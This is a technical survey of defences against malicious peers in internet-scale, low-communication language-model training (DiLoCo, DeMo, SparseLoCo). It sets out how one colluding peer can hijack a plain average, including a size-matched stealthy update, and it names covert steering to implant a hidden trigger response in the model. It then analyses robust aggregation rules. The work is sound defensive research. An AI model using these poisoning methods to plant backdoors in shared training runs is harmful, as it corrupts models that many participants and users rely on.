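# Robust aggregation of pseudo-gradients in low-communication training (DiLoCo, DeMo, SparseLoCo)

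## How low-communication training works and where a malicious peer can interfere

Low-communication training is a family of methods for training one neural network on computers that are far apart and connected by slow links. Training is usually spread over many machines by data parallelism, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own batch of data. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. The machines then average their gradients before each update to the model. This works inside a data centre because the cables are fast, but home connections are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts a typical consumer upload speed at about 60 megabits per second, at which naive data parallelism would need 5,000 years to train a model of 671 billion parameters.

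DiLoCo exchanges updates less often, DeMo sends less data each time, and SparseLoCo does both. This cuts traffic enough for people outside a single company to take part. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of 72 billion parameters that at least 70 different participants trained over the internet, with no list of approved members.

A peer is a participant that trains a copy of the model and sends updates. A malicious peer may send anything, alone or in collusion with others. The literature calls such peers "Byzantine", a term that also covers machines that malfunction. The classical defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average of the updates with a rule that limits how far a minority of malicious peers can shift the result. Much of the theory behind these rules assumes that peers exchange a fresh gradient at every step, which low-communication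 methods violate in different ways.

### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted federated averaging, a method first meant for networks of mobile devices, to language models. Training proceeds in rounds. In round $t$, with $n$ peers:

1. Every peer copies the shared parameters $\theta^{(t-1)}$.
2. Peer $i$ takes $H$ steps of AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, on its own share of the data and without communicating. These are the inner steps, and they end at parameters $\theta_i^{(t)}$.
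3. The peer subtracts where it ended from where it began. The result is its pseudo-gradient, $\Delta_i^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}$.
4. The peers average their pseudo-gradients: $\bar\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i^{(t)}$.
5. An outer optimizer turns the average into a change of the shared model.

The outer optimizer in DiLoCo is Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying sum $m$ of past averages. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, the paper that introduces SparseLoCo, write the step as

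$$m^{(t)} = \beta m^{(t-1)} + \bar\Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha\left(\bar\Delta^{(t)} + \beta m^{(t)}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the outer learning rate and $\beta$ the outer momentum.

A pseudo-gradient is a parameter's value at the start of the round minus its value after a peer's training. If the parameter goes from 5.0 to 4.8, the pseudo-gradient is +0.2, and subtracting it moves the shared model in the same direction as the peer. With no momentum and $\alpha = 1$, the shared model would land on the average of the peers' models. Douillard and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.9$ worked best. In the first round, when $m$ is still zero, the shared model therefore moves by $0.7 \times 1.9 = 1.33$ times the average pseudo-gradient, a third farther than the peers moved on average.

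The main DiLoCo experiment used eight peers and a 150-million-parameter model that had already trained for 24,000 steps. Each peer then ran 128 rounds of $H = 500$ inner steps, with a peak inner learning rate of 0.0004. The fair comparison is a data-parallel run that uses the same computation with a batch eight times larger. That run exchanges gradients 64,000 times, compared with 128 for DiLoCo, which gives the reported 500-fold saving in communication. DiLoCo also ended with a slightly better perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token; lower is better), 15.02 against 15.30. Using the same computation for eight times as many sequential updates reduced perplexity further, to 14.72, but took eight times as long.

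All of the saving comes from frequency. A DiLoCo message is as large as the model itself.

The largest model in that first paper had 400 million parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, later trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with over 100 times less communication than data parallelism, using $H = 30$ as their standard setting. Runs over the internet have also kept $H$ well below 500. Lidin and colleagues used $H = 30$ for Covenant-72B and report $H = 100$ for INTELLECT-1, an earlier DiLoCo run with approved participants. The choice of $H$ matters for security because it sets how much unseen local training each message represents.

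### DiLoCo, DeMo, DisTrO and SparseLoCo compared

Unlike DiLoCo, DeMo has no inner steps. In *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024), each peer adds its newest gradient to a private momentum buffer, a decaying sum of its past gradients. The peer applies a frequency transform like the one in JPEG compression, sends only the largest components, and subtracts what it sent from the buffer. The peers combine these messages and update the model at every step, so DeMo reduces the volume of communication but not its frequency. In what follows, DeMo's "pseudo-gradient" means this compressed momentum.

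SparseLoCo keeps DiLoCo's rounds, but each peer sends only a small fraction (the density) of its pseudo-gradient's coordinates. The peer stores the rest in a local buffer and adds it to later messages, a technique called error feedback.

Sarfi and colleagues trained the same 512-million-parameter model with each method, using eight peers and 10 billion tokens. The sizes in the table come from those runs, except for DisTrO's, which come from a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

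| Method | What a peer sends | How often | Size of one message | Exchanges in the run | Outer momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel AdamW | Full gradient | Every step | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | No outer step |
| DiLoCo | Full pseudo-gradient | Every 15 steps | 512 MB | 163 | Yes, one shared buffer |
| DeMo | Largest components of local momentum | Every step | 10 MB at 0.78% density, 40 MB at 3.12% | 2,445 | No outer step; momentum stays with each peer |
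| SparseLoCo | Largest entries of the pseudo-gradient and error buffer | Every 15 steps | 5.5 MB at 0.78% density, 17 MB at 3.12% | 163 | None; local error feedback takes its place |
| DisTrO | Unspecified in the 2024 report; later, signs of the largest momentum components | Every step | 2.8 MB | 25,000 | None described |

Multiplying message size by the number of exchanges gives about 84 GB per peer for DiLoCo. DeMo sends 24 GB at the lower density and 98 GB at the higher, so it can exceed DiLoCo's total even though each message is a small fraction of the size. SparseLoCo sends between 0.9 and 2.8 GB. These totals follow from the message formats and hardly depend on tuning. The quality comparison is less settled. Sarfi and colleagues measured a clearly worse final loss for DeMo than for AdamW (2.83 at best against 2.69), but Peng and colleagues report that DeMo matches AdamW.

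Nous Research's DisTrO is the least documented of the four. In August 2024, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues reported in *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* that each machine received 86.8 MB per step instead of 74.4 GB, an 857-fold reduction, with no loss of quality. They gave no algorithm, wrote that they did not fully understand why the method worked, and promised a full paper and code. By December 2024, the project's public page, Nous Research's *DisTrO*, listed the DeMo paper and its code as the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO". Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, a later description of the company's training network Psyche, whose code is public, refers readers to DeMo's algorithm and adds two changes. Peers start the next step before the previous step's messages have arrived, and they can send only the sign of each selected component.

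For security questions, it is reasonable to treat DisTrO as DeMo with these additions. However, the 2024 measurements used a variant named DisTrO-AdamW, whose algorithm appears in none of these documents. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company used DisTrO to post-train a 36-billion-parameter model on 24 Psyche nodes.

### What a malicious peer can do

The standard threat model comes from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017). Of $n$ peers, $f$ are malicious, and these $f$ peers know the aggregation rule, see the honest peers' updates before choosing their own, and can coordinate. The aggregator is honest. These assumptions deliberately favour the attacker, because a defence that works under them also works against a weaker opponent. They are also plausible in practice, since in Covenant-72B each peer uploads its pseudo-gradient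 to online storage whose location every participant can see.

A malicious peer can interfere at any point before it sends its message. It can train on poisoned data, skip most of the inner steps, tamper with its optimizer or error buffer, or skip training entirely and send an arbitrary vector. The aggregator receives the same kind of message in every case. The peer cannot directly alter the averaging or the outer step if honest parties perform them, but outer momentum will carry its contribution into later rounds.

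An attacker may want to stop training or to steer it. Stopping it only requires wrecking the model, which is easy to do but also easy to notice because the loss jumps. The operators can then go back to a saved copy and start expelling peers. An attacker who wants to steer training needs the run to succeed and produce a model that looks healthy but has a property the attacker chose, such as a hidden response to a trigger phrase. The attacker has to keep the interference restrained over many rounds, and a normal-looking loss curve is no evidence against this kind of attack.

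Against a plain average, a single peer can do either. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the aggregate is any weighted sum of the updates with non-zero weights, one malicious peer can make it equal any vector $U$. For the plain average that peer sends

$$\Delta_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\Delta_i .$$

Take three peers and a model with two parameters. The honest pseudo-gradients are $(0.2, -0.1)$ and $(0.4, -0.3)$, with an average of $(0.3, -0.2)$. Suppose the third peer wants the aggregate to be $(-1, 0.5)$, which points the opposite way and is about three times as long. It sends

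$$3 \times (-1,\ 0.5) - (0.6,\ -0.4) = (-3.6,\ 1.9),$$

and the three vectors do average to $(-1, 0.5)$. Here the attack gives itself away, since the third message is some eight times longer than the longer honest one.

The peer could instead freeze the second parameter while leaving the first parameter's progress unchanged. The target is then $(0.3, 0)$, and the peer sends $(0.9, 0) - (0.6, -0.4) = (0.3, 0.4)$. This message has length 0.5, the same as the second honest update, so a check on size alone would not flag it.

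This result is algebraic, so it holds for pseudo-gradients of language models without new experiments. It also covers weighted averages, including the weighting by amount of data that Douillard and colleagues used when peers held unequal shares. DiLoCo's outer step doesn't prevent the attack, since every peer that has followed the run can compute $m^{(t-1)}$ and solve for the average that would set the shared model to any parameters it chooses.

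The message formats in SparseLoCo and DeMo somewhat limit what a malicious peer can change, but they don't make the average robust. A SparseLoCo peer that must send 64 of every 4,096 values, as in Covenant-72B, can control only those coordinates in a given round. In DeMo's published algorithm, the aggregator keeps only the sign of the combined momentum, so a malicious peer can choose the direction in which parameters move but not how far.

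DiLoCo's reputation for robustness comes from a test of missing messages, not malicious ones. Douillard and colleagues dropped pseudo-gradients at random and found that perplexity worsened by only 2.1% when each peer missed half of its exchanges. The number of peers is also small in practice. Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 contributors per round, so each carried about 6% of the weight even if it followed the protocol.

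### Why a pseudo-gradient is hard to check

A system can catch bad updates by redoing the work instead of tolerating them. This is simple for an ordinary gradient, because the checker needs only the shared parameters, which everyone has, and the batch, and one pass through the model reproduces the gradient up to rounding. Redoing everything would defeat the purpose of distributing the work, as Blanchard and colleagues pointed out, but spot checks take little compute.

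A pseudo-gradient depends on much more:

$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \mathrm{AdamW}_H\left(\theta^{(t-1)};\ x_1, \dots, x_H;\ s_i^{(t-1)}\right).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_H$ are the batches in order, and $s_i^{(t-1)}$ is the peer's optimizer state at the start of the round. Each gradient is computed at the parameters produced by the previous step, so a verifier cannot check step 300 without first redoing the 299 steps before it. In Covenant-72B, a round takes 20 minutes on at least eight high-end GPUs, and recomputing it to verify one peer would take about the same amount of work.

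Two honest peers with the same starting model and the same batches can produce different pseudo-gradients if their optimizer states differ. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the first average is 0.01, the parameter moves by the full learning rate when the square root is 0.01 and by a tenth of it when the square root is 0.1. Charles and colleagues note that DiLoCo's peers keep these averages from one round to the next.

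Each peer's local optimizer state stays private because sharing it would add too much traffic. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising the state but gave it up because it tripled the traffic without much improving the model. In *DES-LOC*, Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2026) cite the same threefold increase and add that methods which keep the state local lack convergence guarantees. Auditing a suspect's state would not settle much, because the state depends on every earlier round and a malicious peer could invent one that makes its false update appear correct. In SparseLoCo, each peer also keeps a private error buffer. DeMo is easier to check because each message adds only one new gradient, but its momentum buffer is also private and, with a decay factor of 0.999, can hold traces of gradients from hundreds of steps back.

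Even a checker with all the inputs would not get an identical answer. Nous Research explains that two accelerators of the same model can return slightly different results for the same multiplication, and that adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. A check must therefore accept results within some tolerance, which has to be loose enough not to reject honest peers but tight enough to limit what the company calls "subtle and consistent influence by attackers". It describes practical verification as an open problem even for DisTrO, where a message covers only one step. With hundreds of inner steps, each step's rounding differences would carry into the next, so the tolerance would presumably have to be wider, though none of these sources measures by how much.

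There is also no simple reference value to check a pseudo-gradient against. Charles and colleagues note that the averaged pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function. The positive results of Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent, unbiased estimates of one true gradient, so algebra alone is not enough to extend them to DiLoCo, although it is enough to extend the result that averaging fails.

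DiLoCo and SparseLoCo return every peer to the same shared model at the start of each round, which makes submitted updates easier to check. A validator (a party that tests these updates) can apply an update to the shared model and measure the effect, without knowing how the peer produced it. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes Gauntlet, a system for scoring the updates of untrusted peers, and its use in training a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds. The paper reports that the common starting point was critical. When the models of peers and validators were allowed to drift apart, it was no longer easy to tell whether a difference in loss came from the update or from the mismatch between models.

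## How much honest updates differ after many local steps

Most robust aggregation rules judge a peer's update by comparing it with the other updates. This works badly when honest peers disagree with each other almost as much as they disagree with an attacker. The honest spread, meaning how far honest updates lie from their average, therefore limits what such a rule can catch. Several groups have measured agreement between peers while training language models, in each case with honest peers only.

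Their usual measure is the cosine similarity between two pseudo-gradients:

$$\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Two random directions in a billion-parameter space typically have a cosine of about ±0.00003, so even 0.01 is far more agreement than chance would produce.

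### Measurements on language models

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest cosines between peers' pseudo-gradients. In this variant of DiLoCo, peers exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule. The cosine started at about 0.1, stayed close to 0 for most of training and ended at about −0.1. Larger models had lower cosines overall. At every model size, the peers' pseudo-gradients agreed much better in the first transformer layer than in later ones.

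In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity between peers' updates but gave no numerical values. They reported that similarity rose as $H$ increased from 250 to 500 to 1,000. It was higher when all peers drew from the same data distribution than when each had its own cluster of similar documents. With clustered data, it also fell when the number of peers increased from four to eight.

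Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* that peers' updates agree less as the number of peers grows, even when all the data come from one distribution. Their reported averages cover the middle half of training and apply to outer optimizers with momentum.

| Measurement | Peers | Parameters | $H$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo | Mostly 2 | 35 million to 4 billion | 30 or 100 | 0.1, then 0, then −0.1 |
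| Douillard and colleagues, original DiLoCo | 4 and 8 | 150 million by default | 250 to 1,000 | Trends only |
| Khaled and colleagues | 2 to 16 | 150 million | 50 or 500 | 0.30 with 2 peers, 0.10 with 16 |
| Iacob and colleagues, MT-DAO | 4 | 16 to 720 million | 32 | Above 0.95, against the average |

The table gives the sizes and values of $H$ for each paper's runs in general, because the papers do not always state which run produced a given curve. None of these measurements covers DeMo's compressed momentum or SparseLoCo's sparse messages.

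The last row looks like a contradiction, but part of the gap comes from a different measure. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *MT-DAO*, compared each peer's update with the average of all the updates, and that average contains the peer's own update. If $n$ updates have equal length and every pair has cosine $c$, then

$$\cos(\Delta_i,\bar\Delta)=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}.$$

Four perpendicular updates would therefore score 0.5 on this measure. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a pairwise cosine of about 0.87, still far above the values in the other rows.

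The rest of the gap comes from the optimizer. AdamW's momentum usually has a decay factor of 0.9, which gives it a half-life of about 6.6 steps, so only 3% of the starting momentum remains after a round of 32 steps. MT-DAO uses a factor of 0.999, which keeps 97% over the same round, and gives this slow momentum a weight of 0.98 in each step. Peers also average their momentum buffers when they synchronise. Each peer therefore moves mostly in a direction that all of them shared at the start of the round.

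MT-DAO's agreement is weak evidence of honest work, because a peer that did no training could send a scaled copy of the shared momentum and would probably look well aligned.

### From cosine to noise

A small cosine can be turned into an estimate of how noisy each update is. Suppose every honest update is a shared signal plus noise that is independent between peers:

$$\Delta_i = s + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \|\varepsilon_i\|\approx\sigma .$$

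With so many parameters, the noise vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to $s$. The dot product of two updates is then about $\|s\|^2$, and the squared length of each is about $\|s\|^2+\sigma^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$c=\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\sigma}{\|s\|}=\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}} .$$

The noise is 1.5 times as long as the signal at $c=0.3$, 3 times as long at $c=0.1$, and about 10 times as long at $c=0.01$.

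Averaging $n$ updates divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so the average contains as much noise as signal when $n=(1-c)/c$, which is 9 peers at $c=0.1$ and 99 peers at $c=0.01$. With 17 peers, about the number that contributed to a typical round of Covenant-72B, the noise in the average would be 0.7 times the signal at $c=0.1$ and 2.4 times at $c=0.01$. These two ratios are only illustrative, because nobody has published a cosine for that run.

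The same numbers show why comparing peers is hard. If the signal has length 1 and $c=0.1$, the noise has length 3, and two honest updates lie about $\sqrt{18}\approx4.2$ apart. A malicious peer that reverses the signal and adds ordinary noise lies about $\sqrt{4+18}\approx4.7$ from each honest update, only 11% farther. At $c=0.01$ the difference shrinks to 1%. Attackers can exploit this small difference in more deliberate ways.

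Training can be working even when agreement is low. In Douillard and colleagues' Streaming DiLoCo experiments, one peer's model had a loss of 2.77 on its own, while the average of all the peers' models had a loss of 2.68. Averaging removed noise that was hurting each model. A robust rule that keeps only one or a few updates gives up some of that benefit even when nobody is attacking.

The original DiLoCo results also fit a cosine near zero between peers' pseudo-gradients. With clustered data, Douillard and colleagues found that the length of the averaged pseudo-gradient fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of peers, as it would if the peers' pseudo-gradients were perpendicular. At that rate, doubling the peers from four to eight shortens the average by 29%, compared with only 10% if the cosine had stayed at 0.3.

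The model cannot produce negative cosines, because $\|s\|^2$ cannot be negative. A cosine of −0.1 means that the peers' noise terms partly oppose each other, so they are not independent. Different data could cause this. If one peer's data push a parameter up and another's push it down, only these opposing changes remain once the shared signal has faded. Streaming DiLoCo's staggered schedule might also contribute, because the rest of the model already differs between peers while they train any given group of layers. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

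The average cosine also has a lower bound, which depends on the number of peers. The squared length of a sum of $n$ unit vectors is $n+n(n-1)c$, where $c$ is now the average pairwise cosine. This cannot be negative, so $c\ge -1/(n-1)$. Two peers can have a cosine of −1, but an average of −0.1 is impossible with more than 11 peers. The end-of-training figure from runs with two peers therefore cannot hold unchanged for a run with 17.

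### How the spread grows with the number of local steps

The simplest account of a round treats each inner step as a constant bias $b$ plus fresh noise of length $\tau$. After $H$ steps the biases have added up to $Hb$. Independent noise partly cancels, so its total length grows only to $\sqrt H\,\tau$. The ratio of signal to noise improves by a factor of $\sqrt H$, and the cosine becomes

$$c_H=\frac{H\rho}{1+H\rho}, \qquad \rho=\frac{\|b\|^2}{\tau^2}.$$

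This agrees with the rise that Douillard and colleagues saw between $H=250$ and $H=1000$. They explain it similarly, saying that over more steps the noise averages out and the models move in a common general direction.

The formula can also account for much of the difference between the studies' results. If the cosine of 0.30 that Khaled and colleagues measured with two peers came from their runs with $H=500$, the formula predicts 0.08 at $H=100$ and 0.025 at $H=30$, close to the Streaming DiLoCo values. If it came from their runs with $H=50$, the formula doesn't explain the difference, which must then come from batch size, outer learning rate or the staggered schedule.

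Under this simple model, a steady malicious bias is easier to detect when peers exchange updates less often. If a malicious peer adds the same small bias at every inner step, the total after $H$ steps is $H$ times as large, while the honest noise that could mask it grows only by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

A peer that skips training and writes its message directly faces a similar constraint. Suppose it always pushes in the same direction and keeps each push no longer than the honest noise, $\sqrt H\,\tau$. Over $N$ inner steps it sends $N/H$ messages, so its pushes add up to at most $N\tau/\sqrt H$. At $H=100$ this is a tenth of the total possible if peers exchanged messages at every step, even though each message can push ten times as far. Three features of real training weaken this result.

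The gradient shrinks as a parameter approaches its best value, so the bias is not constant. For a quadratic loss, Khaled and colleagues show that $H$ steps with inner learning rate $\eta$ multiply the expected distance from the minimum by $(1-\eta\lambda)^H$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$. The simple scaling holds only while $\eta\lambda H$ is small.

In a steep direction with $\eta\lambda=0.1$, after 500 steps the signal is 10 times its one-step size and the noise is 2.3 times its one-step size. The simple model predicts 500 and 22. Nearly all of this growth happens in the first 30 steps, so in steep directions a longer round adds almost nothing to either. Where the curvature is negative, small differences between peers grow instead of shrinking, and two honest peers can separate permanently. Douillard and colleagues suspected something like this late in training on clustered data,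 when each peer seemed to settle into a different nearby low-loss region.

Curvature may also explain why agreement falls as peers join. Suppose a direction is so steep that every peer forgets its starting point and ends the round at the minimum plus its own noise, with variance $v$. If the outer step is a plain average, the shared model then sits off the minimum by an average of $n$ noises, which has variance $v/n$. In the next round every peer removes this common error and adds new noise of its own. The pairwise cosine is

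$$\frac{v/n}{v/n+v}=\frac{1}{n+1},$$

or 0.33 with 2 peers and 0.06 with 16, not far from the measured 0.30 and 0.10. The calculation leaves out outer momentum and all remaining progress on the loss, so the match may be partly luck. If it is right, some of the agreement between honest peers is a joint correction of the previous round's error. They would push back in the same way against a malicious displacement in a steep direction, but hardly at all in a flat one.

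**Different data.** When peers train on different data, each has its own bias, $b+d_i$. The contribution of $d_i$ to the update grows in proportion to $H$, as the signal does, which is client drift in its simplest form. Once these personal biases outweigh the noise, longer rounds stop improving the cosine. They also stop exposing the attacker, because the effects of a steady malicious push and of an honest peer's unusual data both grow in proportion to $H$. The DiLoCo results are consistent with this, since clustered data lowered agreement and made it vary more between pairs of peers. Late in training, agreement rose when all peers had the same data distribution, but with clustered data only the variation rose.

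**Adaptive optimizers.** AdamW's momentum spreads each gradient over about ten steps, so the noise in neighbouring steps is correlated, but this matters little over hundreds of steps. Each peer's private optimizer state has a more lasting effect, because the differences it causes accumulate over a round like a bias specific to that peer. These differences should be small when all peers draw from the same data, because the states then average over similar batches. The published cosine similarities do not separate this effect from the others.

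### Changing the inner optimizer, and adding more peers

*MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces AdamW, DiLoCo's inner optimizer, with Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Before each step, Muon makes the momentum matrix's singular values roughly equal, so no single direction dominates the update.

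They found that Muon's averaged pseudo-gradient aligns better with the individual optimizer steps behind it, and that Muon's advantage over AdamW appears as the number of peers grows. With AdamW, the singular values of the individual peers' updates collapse during averaging, so much of what each peer learned cancels out. Their theory attributes part of the difference to step size, which varies less under Muon. These results aren't directly comparable with the table above, because they measure alignment with the average rather than pairwise cosine. They still show that honest spread depends on the inner optimizer as well as on the data and $H$, so a threshold tuned on AdamW peers would need retuning for Muon.

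MuLoCo's final models also reached a lower loss than DiLoCo's across sizes from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters. With more than two peers, MuLoCo fell less far behind data-parallel training with the same optimizer than DiLoCo did. At 15 billion parameters, MuLoCo with 16 peers nearly matched MuLoCo with one peer.

With total computation fixed, adding peers or lengthening rounds makes the average worse. In the Streaming DiLoCo runs at one billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues measured a loss of 2.48 with two peers and $H=30$. Either doubling the peers or raising $H$ to 100 gave 2.50, and doing both gave 2.53. At 35 million parameters, the same combined change raised the loss from 3.53 to 3.64. Larger models lost less quality even though their updates had lower cosine similarity, so low cosine similarity is a poor predictor of how much quality averaging loses. In the original DiLoCo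 paper, perplexity improved with more peers, from 15.23 with 4 to 14.95 with 64 on evenly mixed data, but each added peer also added computation.

Loss rises with $H$ even when the cosine also rises. Two peers' updates can be more closely aligned but point in a worse direction than tightly synchronised training would take, because both peers spent the round moving away from the shared model without correction.

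In *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, Agarwala (2026) derives one reason why splitting a fixed batch among more peers hurts. The result is exact for high-dimensional linear regression with plain gradient steps. At fixed learning rates, the leading noise term does not depend on the number of peers $R$, but the next two grow as $R$ and $R^2$. They arise because noise from early steps changes the gradients in later steps, and smaller local batches make this effect stronger. Dividing the inner learning rate by $\sqrt R$ and multiplying the outer one by $\sqrt R$ largely compensates for this growth when $R$ and the inner learning rate are not too large. Agarwala saw similar behaviour in a small image classifier, but applying the result to language models trained with AdamW is an argument by analogy.

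Better averaging rules can recover some of the loss. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for merging separately trained models. The resulting algorithm, IsoLoCo, replaces the singular values of the combined update with their mean, so weak directions count as much as strong ones. It beat DiLoCo in runs with up to 128 peers, and its advantage grew with the number of peers.

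IsoLoCo's goal may conflict with that of robust aggregation. A direction that only one peer contributes is usually weak in the combined update, whether it comes from rare but useful data or from an attack. IsoLoCo strengthens it in both cases, whereas a rule built to resist malicious peers would tend to suppress it.

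## Medians, trimmed means and distance-based selection

The best-known robust replacements for DiLoCo's plain average either aggregate each parameter separately or use the distances between whole updates. Below, $n$ peers send updates $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$ with $d$ parameters each, and at most $f$ of the peers are malicious.

### How the rules work

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the $n$ submitted values, separately for each parameter $k$:

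$$[\mathrm{Med}]_k=\operatorname{median}\big([\Delta_1]_k,\dots,[\Delta_n]_k\big).$$

The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It sorts the $n$ values, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest. Writing $[\Delta]_{k,(j)}$ for the $j$-th smallest value of parameter $k$,

$$[\mathrm{TM}]_k=\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f}[\Delta]_{k,(j)}.$$

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules as replacements for the average in distributed gradient descent.

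The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\mathrm{GM}=\arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|y-\Delta_i\|.$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Minimizing the total squared distance instead would give the ordinary average. Because the distances aren't squared, a distant update has no more influence on the geometric median than a near one. The geometric median has no closed formula, so programs approximate it by iteration.

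Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns the update of a single peer. For each update it finds the set $N_i$ of the $n-f$ nearest updates, counting the update itself, and adds up the squared distances:

$$\mathrm{score}_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2 .$$

Krum selects the update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum averages the $m$ lowest-scoring updates. The original Krum counted one neighbour fewer and needed $n\ge 2f+3$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adopted the version given here, which works whenever $f<n/2$. The other rules have the same limit, and no rule can exceed it, because malicious workers in the majority could pass for the honest ones.

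Suppose four honest peers send $(0.2,-0.1)$, $(0.4,-0.3)$, $(0.3,-0.4)$ and $(0.5,0.0)$, whose average is $(0.35,-0.20)$. A fifth, malicious peer sends $(-3.6,1.9)$, the message that took over the average in the earlier three-peer example. With $f=1$, the honest peers' Krum scores are 0.28, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.40, and the malicious peer's is about 59.

| Rule | Output | Squared error ÷ honest spread |
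|---|---|---|
| Average | (−0.44, 0.22) | 21 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.30, −0.10) | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.30, −0.13) | 0.19 |
| Geometric median | (0.27, −0.16) | 0.20 |
| Krum | (0.40, −0.30) | 0.33 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=4$ | (0.35, −0.20) | 0 |

Only the plain average reverses direction. Multi-Krum recovers the honest average because this attacker's update is so far from the others. The median takes its first value from the third peer and its second value from the first peer, so its output matches no peer's update.

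### Robustness as a number

The last column of the table uses a definition from Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\big\|F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)-\bar\Delta_S\big\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_S\|^2 .$$

Here $\bar\Delta_S$ is the group's average. When $S$ is the honest group, $\kappa$ multiplies the honest spread, measured as a mean squared distance. The inequality has to hold for every group of that size because the aggregator has no information about which peers are honest.

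No rule can achieve $\kappa=0$. Suppose four of five peers send 0 and one sends 1. If the peer that sent 1 is malicious, the four honest peers agree, so the rule must return 0. But that peer might be honest and one of the others malicious. The honest peers then have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. The same argument for $n$ peers, $f$ of them malicious, gives a minimum of $\kappa=f/(n-2f)$.

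The next table compares this minimum with the proven values for 17 peers, about the number in a typical round of Covenant-72B. The values for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, and the others come from Allouah and colleagues. The table also gives the number of operations up to a constant factor, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the approximate geometric median.

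| Rule | Cost | Proven $\kappa$ | 1 of 17 malicious | 4 of 17 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $dn$ | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | $dn\log n$ | $\frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$ | 0.43 | 3.9 |
| Geometric median | $dn+d/\epsilon^2$ | $4\left(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| Krum | $dn^2$ | $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 6.2 | 8.4 |
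| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | $dn^2$ | $\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$ | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Minimum for any rule | | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.07 | 0.44 |

Bareilles and colleagues describe their proof that Multi-Krum is robust as the first. It is the first under this definition of robustness, but weaker guarantees already existed. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) proved that training with Multi-Krum converges, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* bounded Multi-Krum's error by the largest distance between two honest updates.

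The proven values of $\kappa$ are upper bounds, so a rule with a larger value is not necessarily worse in practice. But one real difference is that the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ goes to zero as the malicious share shrinks, while the values for the two medians and Krum do not. Suppose 16 honest peers split evenly between sending −1 and +1, and one malicious peer sends +1. The honest average is 0, but the median and Krum both return 1. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns 1/15.

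### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues repair this weakness with a step that runs before the aggregation rule. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces every update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself:

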